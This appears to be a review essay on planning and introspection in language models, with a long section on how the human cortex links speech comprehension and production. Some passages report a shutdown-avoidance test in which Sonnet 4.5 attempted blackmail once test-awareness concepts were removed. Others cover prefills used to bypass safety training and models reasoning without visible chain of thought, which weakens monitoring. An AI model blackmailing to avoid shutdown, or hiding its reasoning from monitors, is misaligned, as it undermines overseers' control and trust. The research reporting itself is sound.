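*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning, so finding a future word in a model's activations isn't enough to show that the model plans. The representation of the word must cause the model to produce it later (forward planning) and to write a context that suits it (backward planning). For example, after reading "The capital of Texas", a model might already represent "Austin", and that representation might later cause it to write "Austin". But the model would write "is" next in any case, so this wouldn't count as backward planning.

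Researchers tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to choose "an" because the next word will be "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Removing that model's features for the planned noun made it worse at these cases. Multiplying the features by five on failed examples helped, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so those models already had part of the mechanism.

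The planned noun "accountant" seems to work largely through other features, which promote the right article. A simpler explanation would be that the direction for "accountant" overlaps with the one for "an". But when Hanna and Ameisen froze all other features, so that the planned noun could only affect the output directly, most of the effect disappeared. The same test would help with "morning light".

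The Qwen models planned less when they wrote couplets. The largest one produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time. Near the end of the second line, its attention retrieved the sound to match from the end of the first. Steering the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the final rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models. But the new second lines didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original ones did, so the models showed forward planning without clear backward planning. In a few cases, though, the 14-billion-parameter model seemed to plan a short phrase such as "in the night".

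In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reach a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They computed the average difference between activations for two rhyme sounds and added it to the activations at the end of the first line. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. When the researchers then removed the first line and the last word of the second, every model completed the remaining text with the intended rhyme more often than chance. In a separate test with questions, steering towards a different answer also changed the choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 models.

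The two couplet studies disagree less than they seem to. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in place when they tested the new second lines, so the model could still get the original rhyme from it. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which makes it easier to tell whether the second line leads to a rhyme on its own. However, their test doesn't show how early the model began to prepare for the rhyme, because the last two words, such as "in the", might be enough to lead to it. In Gemma-2 9B, two attention heads carried most of the steering effect in four examples, and they mattered mainly towards the end of the line.

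Models also differ in where they store the rhyme. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict the coming rhyme from the activation at the line break. The probes worked better in larger models of the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Ma and Rui then replaced that activation with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time, but the replacement had almost no effect in any of the other models, including Llama-3.1-70B. Replacing the activation at the last word of the first line did change the rhyme in those other models, so they seem to retrieve the rhyme from that word while writing the second line.

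In Gemma-3-27B, information about the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break around layer 30. Five attention heads carry most of it, and passing the new rhyme through only these heads changed the output 57% of the time. The main patching results come from five pairs of prompts, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the contrast between the models is large. This is another case where a probe detects information that the model doesn't use at that position.

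In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot couplet to the small model Gemma-2-2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met their criteria for planning, and the features for "habit" affected the output only immediately before that word. The model did sometimes plan when it wrote code. In one task, it had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. The model already represented this "1" when it wrote the comma that introduced the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed the representation, the model closed the bracket instead and left out the rule.

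Nainani and colleagues looked only for features that the logit lens links to the future word, so they could have missed plans that the model represents in another way. Still, it seems fairly common for a model to use information about a later word, and much less common to shape a whole line around that word. The open models in these studies have at most 70 billion parameters, and nobody has run an equally broad test on the strongest models of 2026.

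### Holding a concept and intending to say it

The features for planned words are also active when the model isn't planning. The "green" feature that Lindsey and colleagues used is active on the word "green" in many contexts, and Hanna and Ameisen found the same for features like "accountant". If a "rabbit" feature is active, the model may be about to write "rabbit", or it may only be using the concept of a rabbit to compute something else.

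A model sometimes has to compute a number without outputting it. To complete the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to calculate 9 but output 27. Lindsey and colleagues found that the features for "4 + 5" make the model more likely to output "9" by default. Together with features that indicate a longer expression, they also activate a path that uses 9 to compute 27. So the same features can promote a word and supply an intermediate result, and other features help determine which effect is stronger.

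The J-lens can't make this distinction, because it covers words the model might say later as well as the next one. Layer depth helps only partly, because the lens mostly shows the next token in the last layers, but Gurnee and colleagues sometimes see next-token predictions in the middle layers too. They acknowledge that they placed the boundary after looking at the data and have no principled definition of the difference between the two kinds of representation. Planned rhymes make the difference harder to define, because a planned rhyme can be an intention to say a word and still appear in the middle layers, many tokens before that word.

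Two of their experiments suggest that the distinction exists in the model. When they told models to ignore a concept while copying a sentence, the concept appeared in the lens more often than when they gave no instruction, though less often than when they told the models to think about it. So a model can represent a concept that it has reason not to mention. In another task, the model needed the J-lens vectors in earlier layers to avoid mentioning a concept, but needed only those in later layers to name it.

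A more direct test would look for a direction that controls whether the model names a concept, regardless of the concept. Researchers could prompt a model to represent a spider and either name it or not, then compare the activations. Removing the direction should stop the model from outputting "spider" but still let it infer that the animal has eight legs. Adding it should make the model name whichever animal it is representing. If no such direction exists, whether the model names a concept may depend on the token position or on a combination of features that differs between tasks.

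This problem limits what a monitor can conclude from a readout. In a test where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, the lens showed "leverage" and "black", the start of "blackmail", while the model read the emails. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but did so in 13 of 180 after Gurnee and colleagues removed the concepts related to being tested. The early readout shows that the model had recognised the opportunity, but not whether it intended to act on it.

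## When the model reads its own output

After a model outputs a token, the program running the model appends the token to the text and feeds it back in at the first layer. Its embedding is the same as if the user had typed it. Chat formats include markers that show whose turn it is, but developers can write text into the model's turn, so the markers don't show who wrote the words.

### Two routes to later tokens

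Adding a token doesn't change anything the model computed at earlier positions, because each position attends only to itself and the positions before it. The program can therefore save the keys and values from every layer and position in a key-value cache and reuse them for each new token. The cache saves a lot of computation but adds no information, since the same model could rebuild it from the text, apart from rounding errors.

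A result can reach later positions through the token the model writes or through the stored keys and values. The token carries much less information. In Llama-3.1-Swallow, choosing one of 128,256 tokens conveys at most 17 bits, whereas the vector at a single layer has 4,096 numbers. In the acronym example, the token "dag" doesn't show that "dig" came second with a probability of 26%, but the keys and values of the upper layers may still carry that information.

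However, the token goes back to the first layer, and the store doesn't. At each layer, attention can read only what earlier positions had computed before that layer. Suppose a model has ten layers and needs four of them for each step of a calculation. One pass can finish two steps, by layer 8. The next position can fetch the result at layer 9, but then it has only two layers left, which is too few for a third step. If the model writes the result down instead, the next pass can use all ten layers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues describe this writing and rereading as the model's only way to reason for longer than its depth allows. (The brain can send activity back through the same areas.)

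Writing could also help when a model computes an intermediate result in too late a layer to use it, as in the small transformers that Zhang and colleagues trained. If a model works out "spider" only in its upper layers, writing the word makes it available to the lower layers, which may be where the model can retrieve the number of legs.

The injection experiments show that the stored keys and values can carry content that never appears in the text. Gurnee and colleagues injected "lightning" only at the user's message, so when Sonnet 4.5 named it in its reply, the word must have come through those keys and values. They tried this because of an earlier result without injection, in which they started the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought. The model's most likely word for that thought was "elephant", which the lens already showed at a comma in the user's message.

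Stored content can also affect later layers without reaching the reply. In *Latent Introspection*, a model denied that a concept had been injected into its earlier context, but the logit lens showed signs of detection that faded in the final layers. Giving the model accurate information about introspection mechanisms raised its sensitivity to injections from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only a 0.6% increase in false positives. The information it recovered about which of nine concepts was present rose from 0.62 to 1.05 bits, still far below the 3.2 bits or so needed to identify the concept reliably if all nine were equally likely.

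### Writing the steps down

Ablating the J-space reduced Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on GSM8K maths problems much less when the model could write out its steps. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps hold what the model would otherwise have to keep in the J-space.

Their arithmetic example fits this explanation. To complete (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 directly, the model relied on representations of 21 and 42 in the J-space, but it seemed able to add 4 and 17 outside it. Once the model writes "4 + 17 = 21", the 21 is in the text too, just as 4 and 17 were. Writing may turn one problem that needs the J-space into several that don't, but the experiment tested only direct answers.

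The ablation may have exaggerated the difference, because it spared the model's most likely next tokens. If the model is about to write "42", the direction for "42" is probably among those spared, but if the model has to use 42 without writing it, the ablation can remove that direction. The model also gets many more forward passes when it writes. Having it write meaningless filler of the same length would show how much of the benefit comes from the content of the written steps rather than the extra passes.

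A model's written steps don't always determine its answer. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly derived the correct answer to a geometry problem, 24, but kept writing 48. It wrote complaints about the mistake in its reasoning, yet still gave 48 as its final answer. Reading the correct result back did not override whatever was producing the wrong one.

Newer models also depend less on writing out their reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, November 2026) found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text.

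This could happen because a stronger model fits more intermediate results into its J-space, where a lens could show them, or because it makes more of the steps automatic, so that they never appear there. Repeating the ablation on direct answers would help distinguish these explanations, because accuracy should fall sharply in the first case but not in the second. The GSM8K result comes from Sonnet 4.5, so it doesn't settle the question for the models of late 2026. The answer matters for monitoring because the institute also found that models can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to, and that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

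### Recognising inserted text

A prefill is text that someone else writes into the model's turn. People use prefills to get around safety training, and evaluators use them to test whether a model would continue bad behaviour that it appears to have started. These tests are less informative if the model can distinguish a prefill from its own output.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) gave Claude models a sentence and asked what word came to mind. He replaced the answer with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked the models whether they had meant to say it. They typically said it was an accident. But when he also injected that word's vector into the activations for the original sentence, they more often said they had meant it, and sometimes invented a reason.

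He repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and smaller but present in many other models. Injecting the vector after the prefill, while the model read the question about it, did not have a similar effect. The timing suggests that the model checks the word against something it computed earlier. Lindsey proposes that an attention head could make the comparison, with the word as the query and the earlier intention as the key. (Theories of human speech include a similar comparison between planned and heard words.)

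As a toy example, let the first number in a vector stand for "bread" and the second for "painting". If the model was about to output "painting", the stored key is $(0, 1)$. The query for the prefilled "bread" is $(1, 0)$. Their dot product is 0, so the words don't match. If the injection changes the key to $(1, 1)$, the dot product becomes 1, and "bread" looks intended.

The experiment doesn't show that the model consults a stored intention. Lindsey injected the vector at the tokens of the sentence, not at the position just before the reply. The model could have treated "bread" as a natural response to a sentence that now seemed to be about bread. He checked whether models could still repeat the sentence word for word, but they might do that from the tokens alone. Changing the activations only at the position just before the reply would be a cleaner test for a stored intention.

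The study's best-known success rate, about 20%, comes from a different test. Opus 4.1 had to detect and name an injected concept before the concept had affected its text. Production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Injection worked best in that test about two thirds of the way through Opus 4.1's layers, whereas the prefill effect peaked just past halfway and was absent at the later layer. The two abilities therefore probably rely on different mechanisms.

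Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test of injected concepts on large open models. They found that models can detect that something is unusual but not reliably identify it, and guess common, concrete words such as "apple". This is a good objection to reading a model's report as a description of its internal state. It is a weaker objection to the prefill result, because Lindsey also injected random concepts for comparison, and the matching concept reduced disavowals more.

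In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested recognition without changing any activations. They wrote 1,527 questions with two options, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games, and kept those that a model answered the same way across seven rephrasings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option and asked the model whether it had written all of its earlier text.

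Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never disowned text that was its own. With the most effective prompting they tried, it recognised 95% of inserted reasoning, so the lower figures partly reflect how they asked. Recognising an insertion also didn't reliably lead the model to resist it:

| Inserted text | Recognised but followed | Not recognised but resisted |
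|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier reply | 4% | 28% |
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |

An unfamiliar style mainly affected recognition, while an unfamiliar preference mainly affected resistance. Another reader could notice an unfamiliar style too, so recognition in this test doesn't require access to stored activations.

Superficial clues mattered in longer tasks as well. The testing software had added hidden formatting tags to messages from GPT-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cited them as a sign that it hadn't written the text. Removing the tags substantially changed the results. Some models were also more likely to claim successful coding work as their own than failed work. Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly all the coding work it saw, including most of its own successes. In an evaluation that asked models to continue seriously misaligned behaviour, Opus 4.5 denied writing 88%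 of the inserted transcripts. Wang and colleagues had no comparable transcripts that the model had written itself, so the 88% could reflect a tendency to deny bad behaviour.

A model can also represent an objection without acting on it. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and lower food costs, then prefilled its answer with the option it disliked. Just after the prefilled choice, the J-lens strongly showed "BUT". The model still argued for the choice in 88% of cases and ended its turn in another 11%. When the prefill was a factual error or a choice that didn't suit the person described, the model argued for it in only 3% of cases. The "BUT" signal was much weaker in the base model, the version before training as an assistant.

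### Reading as the assistant

Training as an assistant also changes what a model represents while it reads. Gurnee and colleagues gave a Claude model and its base model two versions of a message from a user whose pain was gone after taking Tylenol. The dose was a normal 1,000 mg in one version and a dangerous overdose of 8,000 mg in the other. At the word "is" in "all my pain is gone", the assistant model's lens showed "safe" for the first dose and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the second. The base model's lens showed "pain", "now" and "feels" for both. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the warnings appeared in the base model only once it began to write the reply.

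They found the same pattern in three small sets of prompts. In nine prompts, the user mentioned a bereavement while asking for practical help. Words like "sorry" and "grief" ranked higher in the assistant model than in the other model during the user's message, although both models went on to express sympathy. Ten prompts about unnoticed hazards gave similar results. In the last seven prompts, the user asked the model to think of something without revealing it yet, and the assistant model's eventual choice typically appeared in the lens before its turn began.

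A base model has to predict the user's next words, so it needs to represent the user at the token positions in the user's message. An assistant model mostly doesn't have to predict those words, so it can use the same positions to prepare its reply. Attention can then retrieve the stored assessment when the reply begins. But the base model gave similar replies without reacting as early, so early reactions aren't necessary for such replies. To test whether the assistant model uses its early reactions, researchers would have to remove them only at the positions in the user's message and see whether the reply changes.

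The assistant model also seems to track its own behaviour. When Gurnee and colleagues told it to play other characters, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often appeared in the lens at the start of its turn. They also appeared when it read conversations, written by another model, in which the assistant gradually drifted out of character. Neither word ranked highly when the model played its usual role, or when the base model read the same conversations.

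In another experiment, both models were told not to think about a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while copying a sentence. Both copied the sentence perfectly, but the concept usually appeared in the lens anyway. In the assistant model, words beginning with "fail" appeared on 93% of trials and "damn" on 82%, against 17% and 30% in the base model. None of these words appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. They could be a reaction to the failure or to the instruction itself. Distinguishing the two would require comparing trials on which the concept did and didn't appear. The models almost never succeeded, so that comparison would need a task where suppression works more often.

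Studies of injected concepts also suggest that assistant training matters. None of the base models Lindsey tested detected injections more often than it gave false alarms. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that detection was strongest when the model was acting as a trained assistant. Assistant training may mainly teach a model to report the relevant information, so these results don't show that the base models lack it.

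### Current and earlier entities

The format of a representation can also depend on what the text is about at that point. Gurnee and colleagues describe a study by Bogdan and Lindsey, which found that models represent an entity's names and traits in one format while the text is about that entity and in another after the text has moved on. The model could access only the first format when the researchers asked it explicit questions about the information.

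For example, a text might describe Alice, a doctor, and then Bob, a pilot. While the model reads about Bob, its activations may still represent Alice's job, but in the format used for earlier entities. The model may still be able to answer a question about Alice, because attention can reach the keys and values from the part of the text where she was the current entity. The answer presumably comes from there. A probe that finds "doctor" in the activations for Bob's sentence has therefore found information that the model may be unable to report from that position.

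## How the human cortex links understanding and speaking

Sound reaches the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, in the temporal lobes at the sides of the head. A different region, the motor cortex at the back of the frontal lobes, sends commands to the lips, tongue and larynx. To answer a spoken question, the brain has to turn the sound into these commands, usually by working out what the question means.

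Each method for following this route has limits. Functional MRI (fMRI) locates activity to within a few millimetres, but it tracks blood oxygen, which lags behind the activity by seconds. Electroencephalography (EEG) and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measure electric and magnetic fields outside the head, follow activity by the millisecond but locate it poorly. Electrodes inside the brain are precise in both location and timing, but they cover a small area, and only patients who need surgery or an implant have them.

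### From a heard word to its meaning

When a listener hears "kitten", the auditory cortex begins to respond within a few tens of milliseconds. Over roughly the next 100 ms, the neighbouring superior temporal gyrus responds to features that distinguish speech sounds, such as the burst at the start of a "k". *Computational Neuroanatomy of Language* (2026) places the next step, retrieving the word and its meaning from these sounds, in the middle temporal gyrus just below. The word takes several hundred milliseconds to say, so these steps overlap, and listeners start to narrow down the possible words before it ends.

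The best-known sign that the brain is processing meaning is the N400, a negative wave in the EEG that peaks about 400 ms after a word begins. It is larger when the word doesn't fit, as in "he drank a cup of socks". *Do Models Hear Like Us?* (2026) uses a window of 250 to 500 ms to study it. The N400 shows roughly when the brain processes meaning, but researchers still disagree about what the brain is computing. Some link the wave to how predictable the word was, and others to how hard the word is to integrate with the context (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, *Linguistics and Human Brain*, 2026).

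*Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* (2024) reports that some single neurons in the left prefrontal cortex respond selectively to words with related meanings. Their responses depended on what a word meant in its sentence, not on how it sounded.

### From an idea to a spoken word

Hickok (2012) explains in *Computational neuroanatomy of speech production* that most theories of speaking divide word production into at least two stages. The speaker first selects a word with its grammatical properties, then retrieves its sounds. People in a tip-of-the-tongue state seem to have completed the first stage but not the second. Speech errors and the effects of brain damage also suggest two stages.

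Peter Indefrey's 2011 estimates for naming a picture are a common reference for the timing:

| Step | Time after the picture appears |
|---|---|
| Recognise the picture and choose a concept | 0–200 ms |
| Select the word | 200–275 ms |
| Retrieve its sounds | 275–355 ms |
| Arrange the sounds into syllables | 355–455 ms |
| Prepare the movements | 455–600 ms |

The early steps of producing a word depend mainly on the left middle and inferior temporal gyri, and retrieving its sounds depends on the back of the superior temporal gyrus. Frontal and motor areas then prepare and carry out the movements. The estimates combine many experiments and assume that the steps mostly happen in sequence. They also describe single words, whereas a person in conversation usually plans the next word while saying the current one.

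### Two streams

A person can repeat an invented word such as "blick" without knowing what it means, so the brain must have a route from sound to speech that bypasses meaning. Hickok and Poeppel's dual-stream model separates this route from comprehension. The ventral stream runs through the temporal lobes of both hemispheres and maps sound to meaning. The dorsal stream, which is mostly in the left hemisphere, runs from the back of the temporal lobe to the frontal lobe and maps sound to movements of the mouth.

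*The Cortical Organization of Speech Processing* (Hickok and Poeppel, 2007) adds parallel routes within each stream of the model. In the ventral stream, several routes lead from sound to words. In the dorsal stream, one circuit links hearing and movement for single speech sounds, and another links them for longer sequences.

Conduction aphasia, a language disorder that usually follows a stroke, is good evidence for the model. People with this disorder speak fluently and understand conversation well, but they mix up sounds and have trouble repeating long words and nonwords exactly. They often notice their errors and try to correct them, mostly without success. In Hickok's account, the damage affects Spt, an area at the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes that translates between sounds and movements. The auditory and motor systems are intact, so comprehension and fluency survive. But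 the motor system has lost access to the target sounds, which matters most for unfamiliar or complicated words.

The ventral stream contributes to speaking as well as understanding. *A narrative review of the anatomy and function of the white matter* (2023) points out that assigning understanding to the ventral stream and speaking to the dorsal stream fits tasks like repetition, which start from a sequence of sounds. Conversation usually starts from something the speaker wants to say, so it also needs much of the ventral stream.

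### One network for both directions

The language network is a set of frontal and temporal areas, mostly in the left hemisphere, that respond to language much more than to music, arithmetic or other demanding tasks. These areas respond to both spoken and written language, and are distinct from the lower-level areas for hearing and articulation and from the areas for reasoning. People with severe aphasia can still do arithmetic and reason about other people's beliefs (reviewed in Xie and Alanwar, 2026, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*).

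Evelina Fedorenko's group at MIT tested whether this network also serves speaking. In *Precision fMRI reveals that the language-selective network supports both phrase-structure building...*, Hu, Small and colleagues (2022) scanned 41 people. They first located the network in each person by comparing responses to reading sentences and reading nonwords. In each of six broad areas, they kept the 10% of locations with the clearest difference. Locating the network individually matters because its exact position varies from person to person, and averaging across people can blur neighbouring areas together.

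In the main experiment, 29 people described photographs aloud with sentences like "The girl is smelling a flower". The researchers compared the network's response during this task with its response in four other conditions. They measured effect size with Cohen's d, which expresses a difference relative to the variation in the data.

| Compared with | What the comparison controls for | Effect size |
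|---|---|---|
| Looking at a cross | Very little | 1.79 |
| Reading nonwords | Seeing strings of letters | 1.38 |
| Saying nonwords | Moving the mouth and hearing one's own voice | 0.80 |
| A meaning task on the same pictures | Seeing and understanding the picture | 1.51 |

All six areas showed each of these effects. They also responded more to producing sentences than to producing lists of words, so every area was sensitive to combining words. Fourteen of the participants later typed their descriptions without seeing the keyboard or the text, and the network again responded strongly, so hearing one's own voice can't explain the result.

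Responses throughout the network were stronger during production than during comprehension. Hu and colleagues conclude that both draw on the same stored knowledge of language and that production is more demanding. The evidence for the overlap is convincing, but fMRI can't show that the same neurons support both, because even the smallest volume it measures contains hundreds of thousands of neurons.

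In *Coupled neural systems underlie the production and comprehension of naturalistic narrative speech*, Silbert, Honey and colleagues (2014) compared activity over time instead. A storyteller learned to retell a 15-minute story almost identically in the scanner, and two professional actors did the same. The retellings still differed in timing, so the researchers stretched and compressed each recording to match the original, then adjusted the brain data in the same way. For the storyteller, this raised the correlation between the loudness patterns of the recordings from 0.18 to 0.68. The researchers excluded eight of the 33 retellings because they didn't match well enough, leaving 25.

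The same activity recurred across retellings of a story in much of both hemispheres, including areas that help people follow events and characters. These areas overlapped extensively with those active in listeners, and in many of the shared areas the speaker's activity rose and fell with the listeners'. An area could be active in both speaking and listening but serve a different function in each, so this coupling is better evidence of shared processing than overlap alone.

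However, Hu and colleagues object that studies like this one didn't control for simpler perceptual and motor demands. For instance, the speaker also hears the story. Sound can't fully explain such coupling, because Xie and Alanwar report that it disappears when communication fails. In *Linguistic coupling between neural systems for speech production and comprehension*, Zada, Nastase and colleagues also found shared systems for speaking and listening in free conversation, along with activity that passive listening doesn't produce.

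### Where speaking and listening differ

Some studies suggest that the frontal and temporal parts of the network contribute differently. *Syntax-Sensitive Regions of the Posterior Inferior Frontal Gyrus* (Matchin and Wood, 2020) tested a proposal that the frontal part orders words and endings for production, while the back of the temporal lobe handles structure in both production and comprehension. Matchin and Wood found that production and perception engaged the two regions differently. Hu and colleagues, however, found no area that selectively supports combining words in production. The tasks differed, with Matchin and Wood's participants silently articulating phrases of nonsense words and Hu's describing pictures.

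*Commonalities and Asymmetries in the Neurobiological Infrastructure for Language Production and Comprehension* (2021) describes two meta-analyses that pooled earlier studies of sentence production and got conflicting results. One found reliable activity in the left middle temporal gyrus but not in the left inferior frontal gyrus, and the other found the reverse. The position of these areas varies between people, which might explain part of the difference between the results.

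Differences in timing between speaking and listening may be more informative than differences in location. In *Diverging neural dynamics for syntactic structure building in naturalistic speaking and listening* (2024), 16 people retold a television episode in the scanner, and 36 others listened to one of the retellings. The researchers modelled when each word adds structure to a sentence. Speakers' brain activity fit a model that builds structure ahead of the words, while listeners' activity fit one that builds it only once the words have arrived. This makes sense because speakers know roughly what they are about to say. The same brain areas could therefore hold the same knowledge for both tasks but use it in a different order.

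### Single neurons that plan words

Khanna, Muñoz and colleagues (2024), in *Single-neuronal elements of speech production in humans*, recorded 272 neurons in the left prefrontal cortex of five people during awake brain surgery. The patients produced 4,263 words in total. In the half-second before a patient said a word, the activity of 46.7% of the neurons depended on which phonemes (speech sounds) the word contained. For example, some neurons changed their activity before sounds made with the lips, and others before sounds made with the back of the tongue.

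A quarter of the neurons responded to particular syllables. These neurons responded less when the same sounds came in another order or belonged to different syllables. About 11% responded to whether the word had a prefix or suffix, such as the "re-" in "retry". Information about these word parts peaked about 405 ms before speech began, followed by phonemes at 195 ms and syllables at 70 ms.

Three of the patients also listened to words. Of the 126 neurons recorded, 37 (29%) were selective for sounds during listening, and 10 (7.9%) were selective in both listening and planning. If the two properties were unrelated, about 6% of neurons would have both by chance (29% of 21%, the share of planning cells in all five patients). The cells therefore look more like a random mixture than two separate groups, although Khanna and colleagues conclude that the two tasks engage largely distinct cells. The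 result also shows how one small area can appear shared in fMRI even though few of its neurons take part in both tasks.

The recordings may also help explain how people can plan a word without saying it. The five main patterns of activity during planning captured 98.4% of the variance at that stage, but only 11.9% during articulation. A decoder trained on planning activity could still identify the sounds during speech, so the activity didn't change completely between the two stages.

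### From context to keystrokes

Speech movements disturb EEG and MEG recordings, so Zhang, Lévy and colleagues (2025) studied typing instead in *From Thought to Action*. They had 35 skilled typists read a short sentence, wait, and type it from memory. They then trained linear decoders, which work like the probes used on language models, to recover the context, word, syllable and letter from the brain signals.

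Before each typed word, information about the context rose first, followed by information about the word, the syllable and the letter. After the word, this information faded in the reverse order. The first letter became decodable about 220 ms before its keystroke, and the first syllable about 520 ms before the word. Information about the word appeared as early as 1.5 seconds before typing.

The task probably exaggerates how early the higher levels appear. The typists had just read the sentence, so they could hold its meaning and words in memory before planning any movement. The measure of context also included the current word, which makes the first two levels harder to separate. This objection applies less to the order of the lower levels.

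Information about a letter lasted about ten times as long as the keystroke, and up to five successive letters were decodable at once. To see how the brain keeps the letters apart, the researchers trained a decoder at one moment and tested it at others.

| Level | Total time decodable | Time over which one decoder works |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | 1.1 s | 280 ms |
| Syllable | 1.4 s | 320 ms |
| Word | 2.8 s | 360 ms |
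| Context | 3.0 s | 780 ms |

Information about each letter stays available, but the pattern of activity that carries it keeps changing. When a typist is about to press the "i" in "kitten", the "k" is already in a later pattern and the "t" is still in an earlier one. The cortex can therefore represent several letters at once without interference between them.

The typing results seem to conflict with Khanna and colleagues' recordings, because syllables came before letters in typing but after phonemes in speech. The order in speech fits many theories, which hold that speakers retrieve a word's phonemes and then group them into syllables. Typing ends with a keystroke for each letter, so the order may depend on whether the word is typed or spoken. The syllable and phoneme peaks in speech are also uncertain, because they come from few patients and one small brain region.

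### Small patches of motor cortex

Two studies from April 2026 looked at speech more closely in the same two patients, who have amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually causes paralysis. Both have electrode arrays that record while they try to speak. In *Temporal structure of the language hierarchy within small cortical patches*, Gadonneix, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed about 20,000 sentences. They found information about phonemes, syllables and words mixed together within patches 3.2 mm wide, although they had expected high-level information about words in frontal areas and information about sounds in motor areas. On average, about nine of the ten electrodes that best reflected one of these levels were also among the ten best for the other two.

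Part of this overlap may come from the recordings, because an electrode with a clear signal will tend to give good decoding results at every level. Words and their sounds are also correlated, so activity related to one can help predict the other. Still, information about words lasted about a second longer than information about phonemes, which suggests that the decoders weren't detecting only sounds.

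Krasa, Kunz and colleagues (2026) designed the experiment in *Premotor cortex uses a compositional neural geometry to plan words* to separate the sounds. Patients heard nonsense words such as "KahNahSH" and waited for a signal before trying to say them. Some areas already represented all three consonants during the wait. Adding three vectors, one for each consonant in its position, explained 56.8% of the variance in average activity in one area. With four consonants and three positions, this scheme needs only 12 vectors, rather than one for each of the 64 possible sequences. It would also let a speaker plan a word they had never said before.

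The patients planned little beyond the first word. When they prepared three real words, only the first was clearly decodable before they started. The same syllables also produced different activity depending on whether the patient had to say them as one word or two.

Both studies found little information about speech sounds in Broca's area, a part of the left inferior frontal gyrus that textbooks traditionally link to speech production. Both findings come from the same patient, the only one of the two with electrodes there, so they aren't independent evidence. The electrodes also cover only a small part of Broca's area, and the area may have functions that these analyses don't detect, such as building sentences.

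### Predicting one's own voice

A speaker can't rely on hearing alone to control speech. By the time the brain has processed a sound, the mouth has moved on to the next one. Motor control theories therefore propose that the brain uses a forward model, which predicts the effects of a command before feedback arrives. The motor system sends the command to the muscles and a copy, called an efference copy, to the forward model. Sensory areas then compare the prediction with what the speaker hears:

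$$\text{error} = \text{heard} - \text{predicted}$$

Suppose a speaker intends a pitch of 200 Hz. If they hear their voice at 200 Hz, the error is zero and the auditory cortex has little to respond to. If equipment raises the pitch in their headphones to 210 Hz, the error is 10 Hz, and the speaker tends to lower their pitch to compensate.

Experiments support both parts of this account. The auditory cortex responds less to a person's own voice during speech than to a recording of the same sounds, and altering the voice the speaker hears through headphones reduces this dampening. So the effect can't be only a general loss of sensitivity during speech. Houde and Chang (2015), in *The Cortical Computations Underlying Feedback Control in Vocal Production*, interpret such findings as the result of comparing feedback with a prediction. *The Role of Sensory Feedback in Developmental Stuttering* notes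 that theories still differ on where the prediction comes from. The source could be a copy of the command or, for example, a stored memory of how the word should sound.

People also seem to catch errors before hearing them. Hickok gives the example of a speaker who starts to say "vertical" but switches to "horizontal", producing "v-horizontal" too quickly to have relied on hearing the mistake. He takes this as evidence that the brain predicts the sound internally. Some psycholinguists think the brain can detect such errors without using sensory systems, and the speed of the correction doesn't rule that out.

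### Does understanding speech require the motor system?

If hearing helps people speak, the ability to speak might also help them recognise speech. The motor theory of speech perception, which Alvin Liberman and colleagues developed, holds that listeners recognise speech sounds by working out the movements that produced them. The theory was well motivated, because the sound of a "d" changes with the vowel after it while the tongue movement stays similar. The discovery of mirror neurons, which respond both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it, renewed interest in the theory.

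Several findings count against the strong version, in which perception requires the motor system. Many people with damage to frontal speech areas still understand words well. Infants can distinguish speech sounds before they can produce them, and chinchillas can learn to distinguish some of them. Krasa and colleagues also describe recordings from the surface of the brain in which the motor cortex's responses to heard syllables reflect the syllables' acoustic properties and don't reproduce the activity pattern for speaking them.

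Krasa and colleagues' own results show more sharing between listening and speaking. In one motor area, a decoder trained on recordings of a patient listening to a nonsense word also worked when the patient prepared and spoke it, scoring 0.74 in both cases (0.5 is chance). *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) reports similar patterns in the motor cortex of four people for attempted, imagined and heard words. But Krasa's patients knew they would have to repeat what they heard, so they may have begun to prepare while listening.

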